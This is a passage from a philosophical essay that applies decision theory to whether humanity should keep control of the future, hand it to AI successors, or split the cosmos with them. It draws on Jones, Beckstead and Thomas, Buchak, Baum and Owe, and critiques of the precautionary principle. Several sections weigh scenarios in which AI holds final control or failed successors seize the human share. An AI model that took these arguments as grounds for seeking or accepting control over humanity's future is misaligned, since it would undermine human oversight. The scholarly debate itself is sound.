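Häggström guesses that the average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Concave value alone could hardly explain such an answer. If people cared only about their own years, refusing a 1% risk would mean that they considered living to 1,000 barely 1% better than a normal lifespan. It is more likely that they also care about something else, such as their children or the survival of humanity.

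### Richer lives and more lives

Curvature matters far more in economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which models wealth as the main benefit of AI. In the model, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction. People should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point the expected loss from a 1% risk of extinction equals the gain from 10% more consumption. For an average American, this ratio is currently about six, and it rises as people get richer.

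How quickly the figure rises depends on γ, which here measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If utility is logarithmic (γ = 1), the figure reaches ten only when consumption is 55 times as high as today, so people should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. With γ = 3, they should accept a risk of only 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at all for any of these values of γ.

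Any γ above 1 limits how good a year of life can be. With γ = 2, an average American already has about six sevenths of the maximum, so there is little left to gain. Jones calculates that even if AI immediately made consumption infinite, people should accept a one-off extinction risk of no more than about 7% with γ = 2, or 2.6% with γ = 3. With logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, they should accept any risk short of certain extinction. The difference closely resembles the one between the bounded chooser with s = 10 and the chooser with square-root value.

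Jones gets much higher figures for accepted risk, closer to Bostrom's, when AI also extends life. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the accepted one-off risk is about 5% if AI leaves death rates unchanged, but 29% if AI halves them and so doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The risk rises because extra years are valuable even when each year is already nearly as good as it can be. The two models therefore differ more in what they assume AI would give people than in how cautious they assume people are.

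Putting more weight on the distant future can raise or lower the accepted risk. If AI brings only wealth, the accepted risk falls towards zero as people discount the future less, because a failure destroys an enormous number of good years. If AI also halves death rates, Jones finds that people who discount the future very little would accept a risk of about 90%, even with γ as high as 3.

The main gain from succession would be a vast number of new lives, rather than richer or longer human ones. Evidence that people value a second car less than their first doesn't show that each additional happy person matters less. Beckstead and Thomas note that on the standard form of total utilitarianism, the value of creating good lives has no upper limit. To limit the value of a huge successor civilisation, a chooser needs a ceiling on the value of a population as a whole. MacAskill and Assadi describe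 one theory with such a ceiling, bounded total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being and then applies a function that levels off. Neither health economics nor data on consumption can show whether that theory is true or how low its ceiling is.

### Timidity and recklessness

A ceiling on value has drawbacks, but it protects a chooser from betting everything on tiny chances. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this danger with a person on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks like an excellent deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living beyond that night.

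Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for valuing gambles is reckless, timid or non-transitive. On a reckless theory, any sure good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a big enough prize. On a timid theory, a tiny drop in probability is sometimes not worth accepting, however much larger the prize becomes. On a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Maximising expected value is reckless if value has no upper bound and timid if it has one.

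The same series of trades could arise with AI successors. Suppose engineers start with a safe human future of 10 and offer a series of successor designs, each worth ten times as much as the last if it succeeds, but with a 0.1% lower chance of success. A chooser with square-root value accepts every offer, no matter how many there are. A chooser with the bounded function and s = 10 accepts the first three and refuses the fourth, and one with s = 1,000 accepts five and refuses the sixth. Both stop while the chance of success is still above 99%. Many people will think that is far too early if the next civilisation would be ten times larger.

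Timid choosers can also make strange decisions when the odds are ordinary. Suppose ten billion happy years are worth nearly as much as the ceiling allows. One coin toss gives someone ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, but adds one second to the misery on tails. If the extra second matters more than the little value left below the ceiling, the timid chooser prefers the first toss.

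A ceiling on value doesn't rule out bets on very unlikely possibilities. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the people of a utopia have good evidence that their past was wonderful too, but can't exclude a conspiracy to hide centuries of misery. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling and nothing they do now adds much value. So an action that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true might be better than one that helps everyone only if it is false.

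Recklessness has equally serious drawbacks. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite but every possible prize is finite, so an expected value maximiser would swap their winnings for another round however much they had won. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has a similar problem unless it rejects some very plausible principle about when one gamble is better than another.

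Reckless choosers also become obsessed with infinite prizes. If a large enough finite prize is worth pursuing however small the chance of winning it, so is an infinite one. Someone who thinks successors have even a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating infinite value would then give up any finite human future for that chance. They would still have to consider whether humans had a better chance of creating infinite value, but ordinary evidence about how well humans or successors would govern would hardly matter.

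This dilemma matters little when the chance of success is 0.3 and the prize is ten times as good as Keep. It matters more for advocates who would accept very poor odds because the prize is so large. They can't simply dismiss a ceiling on value as timid, since rejecting it would commit them to accepting far worse odds for a bigger prize.

### Happy lives elsewhere

If value levels off as the total amount of good increases, how much value an action adds depends on how much good there already is. With s = 10, the chooser keeps control when nothing else in the universe has value. If distant civilisations already contain 25 units of good, two and a half times as much as our human future, Keep and Hand over are equally good. Above 25 units, the chooser hands over.

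If the total includes value in distant parts of the universe and is large compared with what humanity can add, even a bounded value function is nearly straight over the range humanity can affect. MacAskill and Assadi argue that people with bounded values should therefore often act much as if value were linear, especially if many alien civilisations exist.

The caution that comes from square-root value is even easier to remove. In the standard example, it depends on the steep rise in value just above zero, so a background of only 0.1 makes Hand over better. The happy lives that people have already lived could supply that much if they count towards the total. A failed handover then wouldn't bring the total to zero, and the square-root chooser might have no reason to refuse.

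Many people will find it absurd that the welfare of ancient Egyptians or unreachable aliens could decide whether humanity should hand over control. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if someone could greatly improve hundreds of millions of lives by reducing poverty, it would be implausible to call this trivial just because wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago. As with risk-weighted expected utility, the chooser could avoid this dependence on distant lives by counting only what humanity and its successors do from now on, but they would then no longer be judging the world as a whole.

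### Whether bad outcomes have a limit

An upper limit on the value of good outcomes doesn't determine how to value terrible ones. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which the whole solar system supports beings who live long lives of excruciating suffering. It seems clear that a future ten times larger would be many times worse, and doubling the suffering seems to matter a lot however much there already is.

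A lower limit on value would also encourage reckless gambles. Suppose people in a future full of suffering could use a technology that would either end it painlessly or make it ten times larger. If the larger future is ten times as bad, they should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. Now suppose bad outcomes level off in the same way as good ones, with s = 10 and an initial 1,000 units of suffering. A chance of just 0.9% would then be enough, because the future's value would already be close to the lower limit. Beckstead and Thomas regard such extreme risk-seeking as even less plausible than timidity about good outcomes.

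But if good outcomes have a ceiling and bad ones have no floor, the chances of catastrophe dominate the decision. In the earlier two-tailed example, Keep had a 0.1 chance of a terrible future worth −50 and Hand over had a 0.05 chance. Suppose we leave the −50 unchanged and limit the good outcomes with the function 10v/(v + 10), which is close to v when v is small but never reaches 10. The good human future falls from 20 to 6.7 and the good successor future from 100 to 9.1. Keep then has an expected value of −1.0 and Hand over has 0.2. If we swap the two chances of a terrible future, Keep has 1.5 and Hand over has −2.3. As with the risk function p², the option with the smaller chance of a terrible future comes out ahead.

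An empty future, valued at 0, again beats Keep in the first version and Hand over in the second. MacAskill and Assadi give an extreme example. Humanity or its successors could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If a common-sense utopia around one star already has close to the maximum possible value, but suffering keeps getting worse as it spreads, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of that future would make survival bad on average.

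## Dividing the future between humans and AI as a hedge

In the options considered so far, either humans or AI successors control the whole future. But space is big enough to share, and someone torn between Keep and Hand over might want to give each side part of it, much as investors spread their money. Whether cautious rules favour a split depends on what the human share would be worth and whether both shares could fail at once.

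### Earth for humans and the stars for AI

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that humans could have unfettered control over the solar system and "a big slice of resources", while AIs direct the rest of the cosmos towards whatever is morally most important. Most people don't strongly want to use distant galaxies, which would take so long to reach that anyone who cares little about the far future would hardly miss them. The essay offers this as a compromise for people who fear losing their say or who dislike the conclusions AI moral reasoning might reach, not as insurance against an empty future.

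Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, argue for dividing the cosmos as insurance. They would preserve Earth and its surroundings for humans and other living things, and rearrange the rest of the reachable cosmos to produce as much moral value as possible. If the rearranging failed, for example because an AI told to maximise happiness filled the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, there would still be value on Earth. They also hope their plan could prevent a war over whether to build such an AI. They cite earlier versions of the idea, including Bostrom's proposal to spare the Milky Way while AI turns almost everything else into matter that experiences pleasure.

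*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a compromise that divides resources by kind of being instead of by region of space. Digital minds would get the vast majority and humans the rest. Both groups might find this acceptable because a world with huge numbers of digital minds would produce far more than one without them.

The essay *Stratified Utopia* uses a bargaining model to show why dividing resources by distance could suit both sides. Suppose people with everyday values care 100 times as much about nearby resources as about distant ones, and people who want to maximise total wellbeing care 100 times as much about distant ones. If each group gets half of everything, each scores 50.5. If the first group gets everything nearby and the second gets everything distant, each scores 100. The essay gives such a future only about a 5% chance, partly because the division might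 not last.

### When a split beats either extreme

Buchak studied a smaller version of this choice, in which a donor can give $200 to one charity or $100 to each of two. Every $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good, depending on how effective the charity is. A donor who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to split the money. They give it all to the charity that is more likely to be effective, and if the two are equally likely, they are indifferent between all divisions.

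A risk-avoidant donor who thinks the charities are equally likely to be effective prefers to split, unless the charities' results are perfectly correlated. If each charity has a 50% chance of being effective and r(p) = p², giving everything to one charity scores 2.5. Splitting scores about 2.6 if the results are independent, and 3 if it is certain that exactly one charity will be effective. The donor may prefer to split even if one charity is slightly worse on average.

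Buchak's article is about philanthropy, but the same arithmetic applies to a future that people can divide. Suppose each side's half is worth half as much as the whole would have been. In the standard example, an equal split then yields 5 if the successors fail and 55 if they succeed. The table compares this split with giving the whole future to either side.

| Rule and example | Keep | Equal split | Hand over |
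|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, standard example | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| REU with r(p) = p², standard example | 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Square-root value, standard example | 3.16 | 3.79 | 3.00 |
| REU with r(p) = p², risky Keep | 7.2 | 9.1 | 9.0 |

In the second row, the p² chooser gains nothing by splitting, because Keep has no risk. Each percentage point of the future given to AI lowers the score by 0.01, so keeping everything is best.

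The square-root chooser clearly prefers to split, because this person values the first few units of good most and the human share secures them even if the successors fail. The best division gives AI about 58% of the future and is worth 3.80. Offering a split could reveal why someone refuses the standard bet, because the square-root chooser would accept the split and the p² chooser would not.

In the last row, the human future is worth 20 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, and its result is independent of the successors'. Because a split now spreads the risk across two uncertain futures, it has a 72% chance of producing something of value, compared with 60% for Keep and 30% for Hand over. The split wins, but only by about 0.1.

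### Splitting when the odds are unknown

Ambiguity aversion favours splitting in fewer cases, and Buchak shows that it does so only if the unknown probabilities constrain each other. Suppose each charity's chance of being effective is either 0.25 or 0.75. If both chances could be 0.25 at once, a maxmin donor values a split at 2.5, the same as giving everything to one charity. But if one chance must be 0.75 whenever the other is 0.25, the split has an expected utility of 3 either way, and the donor prefers it.

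In the standard example, only the successors' chance of success is unknown, so no other unknown can offset it. If that chance is between 0.05 and 0.5, an equal split has a lowest expected utility of 7.5, midway between 5 for Hand over and 10 for Keep.

Moral disagreement could make dividing the future between humans and AI a hedge. Suppose either ordinary human values or the conclusions of AI philosophers are right, and the side that is right would create a future worth 100 while the other would create one worth nothing. If the chance that humans are right could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, giving the whole future to either side has an expected utility that could be as low as 20. An equal split is worth 50 whatever the chance is. Baum and Owe recommend their plan partly to address this kind of uncertainty, since it acts on both moral views.

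### Risks that exist already

Even a risk-avoidant donor may have no reason to split if the world is already risky. Buchak describes three such situations:

- One charity protects against an existing danger, so it should get all the money, just as a disaster that only AI control could prevent would favour Hand over.
- The world is so uncertain that giving everything to the charity with the higher expected utility stochastically dominates splitting, as in Tarsney's theorem.
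- Other donors have already given heavily to one charity, so a cautious donor should give everything to the other. A distant civilisation's bet on AI favoured Keep for the same reason when its result was tied to ours.

Good things elsewhere in the universe can remove the square-root chooser's reason to split the future, even if their amount is certain. Once the rest of the universe contains about 7 units of good, no division is better than handing everything to AI.

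Buchak points out that splitting can still be right when the stakes of the decision are much larger than the existing risks, as when all donors decide together. Dividing every reachable galaxy would be a very large decision, but it might still look small to someone who also counts the galaxies we can't reach.

### Whether humans could keep their share

A human share works as insurance only if humans still have it after the successors have failed, which is doubtful if the successors control nearly everything else. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) finds that when two groups of the same species race to settle the universe and can see each other's actions, the one with more resources completely shuts out the other. The stronger side might not have to fight. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company could outgrow all its rivals by taking unclaimed resources in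 the solar system, which might give it a billion times the energy that reaches Earth from the sun.

A treaty might do little to protect the human half. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights are even more fragile than human survival, since nothing in nature obliges an AI to respect them. In the standard example, the square-root chooser should prefer an equal split to Keep only if failed successors would have less than about a 40% chance of seizing the human half.

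Distance gives humans some protection if defending a star system is much easier than attacking it. But Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes dangers that good defences can't stop. If physics allows it, a reckless civilisation might trigger a collapse of empty space that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. A civilisation could also fill its own region with suffering, and its neighbours might be unable to intervene. Punishment would come too late, because news of a crime in one galaxy could take millions of years to reach the next.

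The essay's solution is to send a superintelligent "nightwatchman" with every probe that leaves the solar system. It would stop the colonists from seizing other people's property, creating astronomical suffering or endangering the universe, and would otherwise let them govern themselves. It would have to be more powerful than anyone else in the colony to do this reliably. The plan requires a nightwatchman in every inhabited star system, including ours. Humans would have to trust an AI with final control over their own share, which is already a limited form of handover.

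If all the nightwatchmen had the same design, one bug could endanger every colony. Using many designs would avoid that but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. Forethought would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the machines would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

### Failures that spread to both halves

The narrow win for splitting in the risky version of Keep depends on the two halves being independent. If the successors can succeed only when humans would also have succeeded, the split scores 8.1 and loses to Hand over's 9.0. If the successors can succeed only when humans would have failed, the split scores 11.7 and wins easily.

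Dividing the future also creates risks. If the chance that the two sides would destroy each other in a war were more than about 0.6%, the independent split would lose its advantage over Hand over.

How closely failure in the AI region is linked to failure in the human region depends on why the successors fail. If they kept their agreements but felt nothing, their own region would be without experience but the human one would be unharmed, so a division would be good insurance. It would protect poorly against successors that wanted the sun's energy for some worthless project. Baum and Owe concede that their plan protects Earth only against an AI that optimises the wrong thing within its own region, and that a failure to maintain the boundary could destroy both parts. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* thinks property rights might survive, but says that nobody would get anything if AI were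 misaligned.

Dividing the future among several kinds of successor could also reduce risk. Baum and Owe consider dividing the cosmos into parts and optimising each according to a different moral view. Suppose two successor civilisations each get half, and each has an independent 0.3 chance of success. The p² chooser, who refused both a full handover and a split with humans, scores this at 13.4, compared with 10 for keeping control, and so would hand over everything to two different successors. But if no machine can be conscious, both would fail together, and with perfectly linked results the score falls back to 9.

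### What the human share costs

For someone who maximises expected utility and thinks value grows in proportion to resources, an equal split in the standard example is worth 20, a third less than Hand over's 30. Giving humans only a small share would sacrifice much less. Baum and Owe use an estimate of at least 100 billion galaxies, so even if only a small fraction are within reach, leaving the Milky Way to humans would barely reduce what AI could achieve.

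But under the same assumption, a human share small enough to sacrifice almost no value also provides almost no insurance. If a human future is worth 10 because humans would fill the cosmos, a human future in 1% of it is worth only 0.1. With AI in charge of the other 99%, the p² chooser scores the split at 9.01, hardly better than a full handover.

The result is very different if nearby resources are enough for most of what makes a human future good. Suppose humans get 99% of their 10 from those resources, and the successors can still make a future worth 99 with the rest. The division then yields 108.9 if the successors succeed and 9.9 if they fail. Its expected utility is 39.6, and the p² chooser scores it at 18.8. Even if failed successors had a 50% chance of seizing the human share, the score would be about 13.1. Maximin still favours Keep, because 10 is more than 9.9. With values like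 these, even people who aren't cautious would want a division, because it gives them nearly everything they could get from either option.

But people may want more than their nearby share. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a reply to a scenario in which people own galaxies, argues that how long someone can live will depend almost linearly on the energy they control. If so, someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one, and even people with ordinary wishes would have a reason to want distant galaxies. To avoid permanent inequality, the post suggests allocating only the first 1,000 light years now and deciding later about everything farther away. The same approach would let humans see how the first successors behaved before giving them more.

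People may also object to what happens in the other side's region. Bentham's Bulldog admits that most people might be horrified if the best use of distant space turned out to be creating enormous numbers of barely good lives. For a critical-level theorist, the AI share could then make the division worse than Keep. Bentham's Bulldog also expects that people might make serious moral mistakes in their own region, but accepts this in exchange for having good values guide the rest of the universe.

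## Precaution when handing over and waiting are both risky

Keeping the future, giving it away and sharing it could each end in catastrophe. This is a problem for anyone who opposes succession on the principle that nobody should take a step that might be catastrophic. The principle forbids a handover, because successors might leave the future empty or fill it with suffering, but it also forbids keeping control, because humans might destroy themselves or set up a permanent tyranny. Critics of the precautionary principle have long made this objection about medicines and power stations, and it applies easily to AI succession.

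### Why strong precaution forbids both options

The version of the precautionary principle most exposed to the objection is the one the philosopher Neil Manson called the catastrophe principle. According to Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, Manson found that every version names a possible harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. In the catastrophe principle, the harm is a catastrophe and the standard of evidence is merely that nobody can rule it out.

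Manson's objection resembles the problem of rival gods in Pascal's wager. For all anyone knows, a precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe. Manson didn't discuss AI, but similar stories about handing control to AI are easy to invent. Perhaps aliens destroy every civilisation run by machines, in which case humans should keep control, or every civilisation run by animals, in which case humans should hand it over.

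In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) reached a similar conclusion without relying on far-fetched threats. He considered a strong precautionary principle that calls for regulation whenever a risk is scientifically plausible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argued that it forbids every course of action, including inaction. Long drug trials protect patients from bad medicines but also deprive them of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may make a country burn more coal. Even the expense of a regulation could kill people by making them poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. One careful study estimated one death for every $15 million spent.

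Refusing a handover has similar dangers. People might die of diseases that the successors would have cured, and nuclear weapons would stay in human hands. Enforcing the refusal for centuries might require close surveillance of anyone able to build a successor, which would make tyranny more likely.

Sunstein thinks people overlook such dangers partly because a loss feels worse than a missed gain, and because unfamiliar risks worry them more than familiar ones. In the standard example, a failed handover loses 10 and keeping control when the successors would have done well forgoes 90, but only the 10 feels like a loss.

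Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. But with succession, the dangers on both sides are about as severe as dangers can be. People disagree about which are more likely, and a principle based only on whether a catastrophe is possible can't help them decide.

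### Paralysis, silence and defaults

A cautious rule might go wrong by forbidding every option, leaving the options unranked, or favouring whichever one people treat as the default.

A rule that forbids any option with more than a 1% chance of a terrible future would forbid both options in the earlier two-tailed example, where that chance was 10% for Keep and 5% for Hand over. Keep is twice as likely to lead to a terrible future, but this makes no difference under the rule, which tests each option against a fixed limit and doesn't compare them.

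A different rule might rank one option above another only if the first makes every kind of catastrophe less likely. In the same example, a handover is less likely than waiting to make the future terrible but more likely to leave it empty. This rule therefore doesn't rank the two options, and a chooser may take either.

Values can also leave options unranked, even when the probabilities are known. Someone might have no common measure for the happiness that successors would create and the human traditions that would disappear. For such cases, Stewart (2025) describes a rule in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that permits any option that comes first on at least one reasonable ranking. Suppose one ranking puts Keep first, a shared future second and Hand over third, and another reverses that order. The chooser may then keep control or hand it over, but may not share the future, because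 sharing comes first on neither ranking.

Other rules require proof of safety before any change. The Wingspread statement, from a 1998 conference of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. If humans are firmly in charge, the advocates of succession must prove that a handover is safe. They can't, so humans stay in charge. But if companies and governments are already passing more decisions to AI every year, the people who want to stop this are the ones proposing a change. Since they can't prove that human control is safe either, the handover continues. The rule leads to opposite choices depending on which future is the status quo, even if the value and likelihood of each future stay the same.

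### Peterson's impossibility result

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the conditions of the more powerful of his two theorems:

- If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other act, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
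- If a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- If one act turns out at least as well as another in every state, people do not prefer the other.
- People can rank all acts, and their preferences are transitive.

Here "fatal" means only bad enough to call for precaution. Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all of these conditions. Because the other conditions seem reasonable, he concluded that people should give up precaution as a decision rule.

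The conflict is mainly between precaution and trade-offs. Suppose an act has a 0.25 chance each of gaining 10, gaining 5, losing 5 and losing 10, and only the loss of 10 is fatal. Moving 0.1 of probability from the gain of 10 to the gain of 5 lowers the average by 0.5, and moving 0.1 from the loss of 10 to the loss of 5 raises it back by 0.5. Someone who goes by averages will therefore consider the new act as good as the original. But the changes also reduce the chance of a fatal loss from 0.25 to 0.15. If that difference is large enough to matter, the precaution condition requires people to prefer the new act, so the two can't be equally good.

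### Can precaution allow any trade-offs?

Boyer-Kassem thinks Peterson assumed what he needed to prove. People call an outcome fatal because they think ordinary gains can't make up for it, but under the trade-off condition, they can. If so, the contradiction between the two conditions is unsurprising, and people who believe in precaution can reject the trade-off condition.

Stewart replies by proving that precaution conflicts with even a much weaker trade-off condition. This condition assumes only that people can identify the acceptable options, not that they can rank them all. It requires just one pair of acts, with the same possible outcomes, in which the act that is sufficiently more likely to be catastrophic is still acceptable. Gains and risks don't have to balance exactly.

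The following example applies the result to succession:

| | Terrible future (−50) | Modest future (10) | Very good future (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Hand over | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

If doubling the chance of a terrible future counts as a sufficient increase, the precaution condition forbids handing over here. Anyone who thinks handing over is permissible must then reject that condition. A person can consistently refuse every such increase, but they must accept that a 0.97 chance of a very good future can't justify one extra percentage point of risk.

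Risk-weighted expected utility does allow this trade. With r(p) = p², Keep scores about 8.8 and Hand over about 92.3. Buchak notes that her rule satisfies the conditions Peterson appeals to, as long as the risk function always rises with probability. People can therefore give extra weight to catastrophes without violating those conditions, provided they don't give catastrophes absolute priority.

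Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's precaution condition depends only on the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can try one of two methods. The first would kill the team in one fairly likely situation, and the second would kill it in many situations that are each less likely. Peterson's condition can favour the second method even if that method is more likely to kill the team overall.

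The same could happen with succession. If a handover could fail in one way with a probability of 0.2, and human control could fail in ten separate ways with a probability of 0.05 each, comparing 0.2 with 0.05 would favour Keep, even though the total chance of catastrophe under human control would be 0.5. Stewart's version avoids this mistake by adding up the probabilities of all the situations that lead to the same catastrophic outcome.

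Boyer-Kassem's remaining objection is that Peterson's theorem requires a list of possible outcomes, whereas precaution matters most when nobody can draw one up. People who released chlorofluorocarbons, for example, did not foresee damage to the ozone layer. Similarly, nobody can list everything a superintelligent civilisation might do with a galaxy. Stewart answers that the list can be rough and open to revision, but that precaution has no interesting application without some idea of the relevant outcomes. For succession, broad categories such as good, empty and terrible may be enough.

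Another of Stewart's theorems is more damaging to a simple kind of caution that counts only the total chance of catastrophe. Suppose two designs for AI successors each have a 0.3 chance of making a good future. The first has a 0.6 chance of leaving the future empty and a 0.1 chance of making it terrible, while the second has a 0.1 chance of leaving it empty and a 0.6 chance of making it terrible. If both outcomes count as catastrophes, each design has a 0.7 chance of catastrophe, so this kind of caution permits either. But other things being equal, a smaller chance of a terrible future is surely better, so only the first design should be acceptable.

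Using the severity of the catastrophe to break ties would help only when both designs have exactly the same total chance of catastrophe. If the first design's chance of an empty future rose to 0.61 and its chance of a good one fell to 0.29, its total chance of catastrophe would be 0.71. The rule would then require the second design, even though it is six times as likely to make the future terrible.

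### Ignoring small risks

Few defenders of precaution would refuse every tiny increase in the chance of catastrophe, so they usually let people ignore small increases. Stefánsson (2018) proves in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that ignoring them causes its own difficulties, given fairly weak assumptions about trade-offs.

One approach is to ignore small differences in risk, but this can make preferences circular. In a gradual handover of 100 steps, each step might bring some benefit and add 0.001 to the chance of a terrible future. If people may ignore differences smaller than 0.01, they should prefer taking each step to stopping just before it. But the whole series adds 0.1, which is too much to ignore, so they should also prefer the starting point to the end.

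The other approach is to ignore risk as long as the total stays below some threshold. This avoids the circle, but Stefánsson shows that people then can't judge policies one at a time. Suppose the threshold is 0.01. Putting AI in charge of the courts might carry a risk of 0.006, and so might putting it in charge of the army. Each policy is acceptable alone, but together they exceed the threshold. A planner would have to evaluate together all the policies they will ever consider, which Stefánsson regards as impossible in practice.

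### Realistic threats and consistent precautions

Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic would rule out the aliens. But it leaves both the danger that successors feel nothing and the danger of nuclear war, so the objection still applies to both options. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel explains why no standard of evidence can reliably remove the objection. However high people set the standard, the harmful effects of a precaution may meet it too.

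Turner and Hartzell observe that if the standard of evidence is too high, the precautionary principle no longer applies where science is uncertain, which is where people wanted to use it. In the case of succession, a demand for strong evidence might exclude the threat of unconscious successors, because nobody knows how to test for consciousness, but not the threat of factory farming across the galaxy, because factory farms already exist. The principle might then count only against human control.

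Steel also rejects the reply that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, so people should refrain from acting when in doubt. Regulations are themselves acts that can cause harm. A government that bans AI successors can't claim to have refrained from acting if the ban leads to disaster.

His own solution is to require that precautions be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that justifies it doesn't also recommend against it. Among consistent precautions, the less costly ones are more efficient.

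Steel's examples concern the environment and war, but the consistency test is also useful here. The rule "Reject any option that could plausibly lead to a terrible future" fails the test, because human control could also lead to one. The rule "Do nothing irreversible that could plausibly lead to a terrible future" does better, because it counts against a permanent handover but not against another year of human control, after which humans could still hand over. It could therefore justify a delay, but probably not a permanent ban, which might itself become irreversible and help a tyranny to last.

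Other versions that pass the test could favour a handover. One might reject any option that is likely to continue a cruelty already happening on a large scale. Because of factory farming, this version might count against human control and in favour of a handover to AIs with a good record of caring about animals. So the consistency test excludes some bad arguments for caution, but people still have to choose between the versions that pass. Steel would avoid versions that let scientific uncertainty lead to paralysis, but neither of these obviously does.

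Efficiency is more helpful when there are options besides a ban and an immediate handover. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precaution: avoiding a risky activity, making harm less likely, limiting the harm and repairing it afterwards. For a handover, these could mean refusing it, testing the successors, reserving a region for humans or preparing to take back control. If a reversible trial would protect people as well as a ban, it would be the better precaution, because a ban would also give up any good the successors might do. Delay also does harm. Bostrom stresses one example, the deaths of people whom superintelligence might have saved.

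### Ranking whole futures

A more general way to avoid paralysis is to compare the options with each other instead of asking whether each might be catastrophic. Keeping control is then one option among several, with its own chances of going well or badly. Maximin, REU and maxmin expected utility all give each option a value and permit any option with the highest value, so they can't forbid every option. In the two-tailed example, maximin values Keep and Hand over equally at −50 and permits either, while the p² chooser hands over.

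A third option is to wait and then hand over. Suppose humans have a 2% chance of destroying themselves in the next decade and no chance of doing so later. With r(p) = p², keeping control for good now scores about 9.6, instead of the 10 in the standard example, and handing over at once still scores 9. If a decade of research would raise the chance of a successful handover from 0.3 to 0.4, waiting and then handing over has a 0.392 chance of yielding 100 and scores about 15.4. It remains the best of the three plans as long as research would raise the chance of success to at least 0.32. The comparison has to include both the 2% risk during the delay and the handover at the end, so waiting is neither automatically safe nor the same as refusing to hand over.

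Stewart suggests combining trade-offs and precaution in two steps. The first removes all but the E-admissible options, which are those that are best under at least one probability assignment. The second applies maxmin to the remaining options. If the chance of a successful handover is between 0.05 and 0.5, both Keep and Hand over pass the first step, and the second selects Keep.

But the two-step rule can discard a good hedge. In the earlier example of human values against those of AI philosophers, an equal split was worth 50 whatever the odds, while Keep and Hand over could each be worth as little as 20. Suppose keeping the peace lowers the value of the split to 49. The split is still the best option under maxmin alone. Whatever the odds, though, either Keep or Hand over is worth at least 50, so Stewart's first step discards the split. The second step then leaves Keep and Hand over tied.

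Stewart also describes a proposal by Paul Bartha and colleagues that reverses the order, so that people try to avoid catastrophe first and maximise expected utility only afterwards. Followed strictly, this rule would require giving up any prize, however large, to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion. Some people dislike both orders because they think a large advantage on one criterion should be able to outweigh a slight disadvantage on the other. REU allows this because it gives each option a single score.

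### Caution about the difference one makes

The choice of default can still matter to people who calculate carefully, if they are cautious about their own effect on the future rather than about how the future goes. The philosopher Hilary Greaves illustrated the distinction in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Someone who wants to be nearly certain of making a difference shouldn't work on preventing human extinction, because one person's work is very unlikely to change whether it happens. This reasoning doesn't apply to people who are risk-averse in the usual sense, because they care about how well the world goes.

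In *Better difference-making views*, Michael St Jules sets out the usual way of calculating with this kind of caution. The chooser picks a default D, such as doing nothing, and then looks for the option A that maximises

$$E[u(A - D)]$$

where A − D is the difference in value between the two options in each state, and u is a concave function. One simple function of this kind counts every loss four times as heavily as a gain of the same size. The table applies it to the standard example.

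| Default | Alternative | Difference if successors would succeed (0.3) | Difference if they would fail (0.7) | Score of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Hand over | +90 | −10 | −1 |
| Hand over | Keep | −90 | +10 | −101 |

Staying with the default makes no difference, so it scores 0 and ranks highest in both rows. A chooser who treats human control as the default therefore keeps it, while one who treats AI control as the default hands control to AI, even though they agree on every value and probability.

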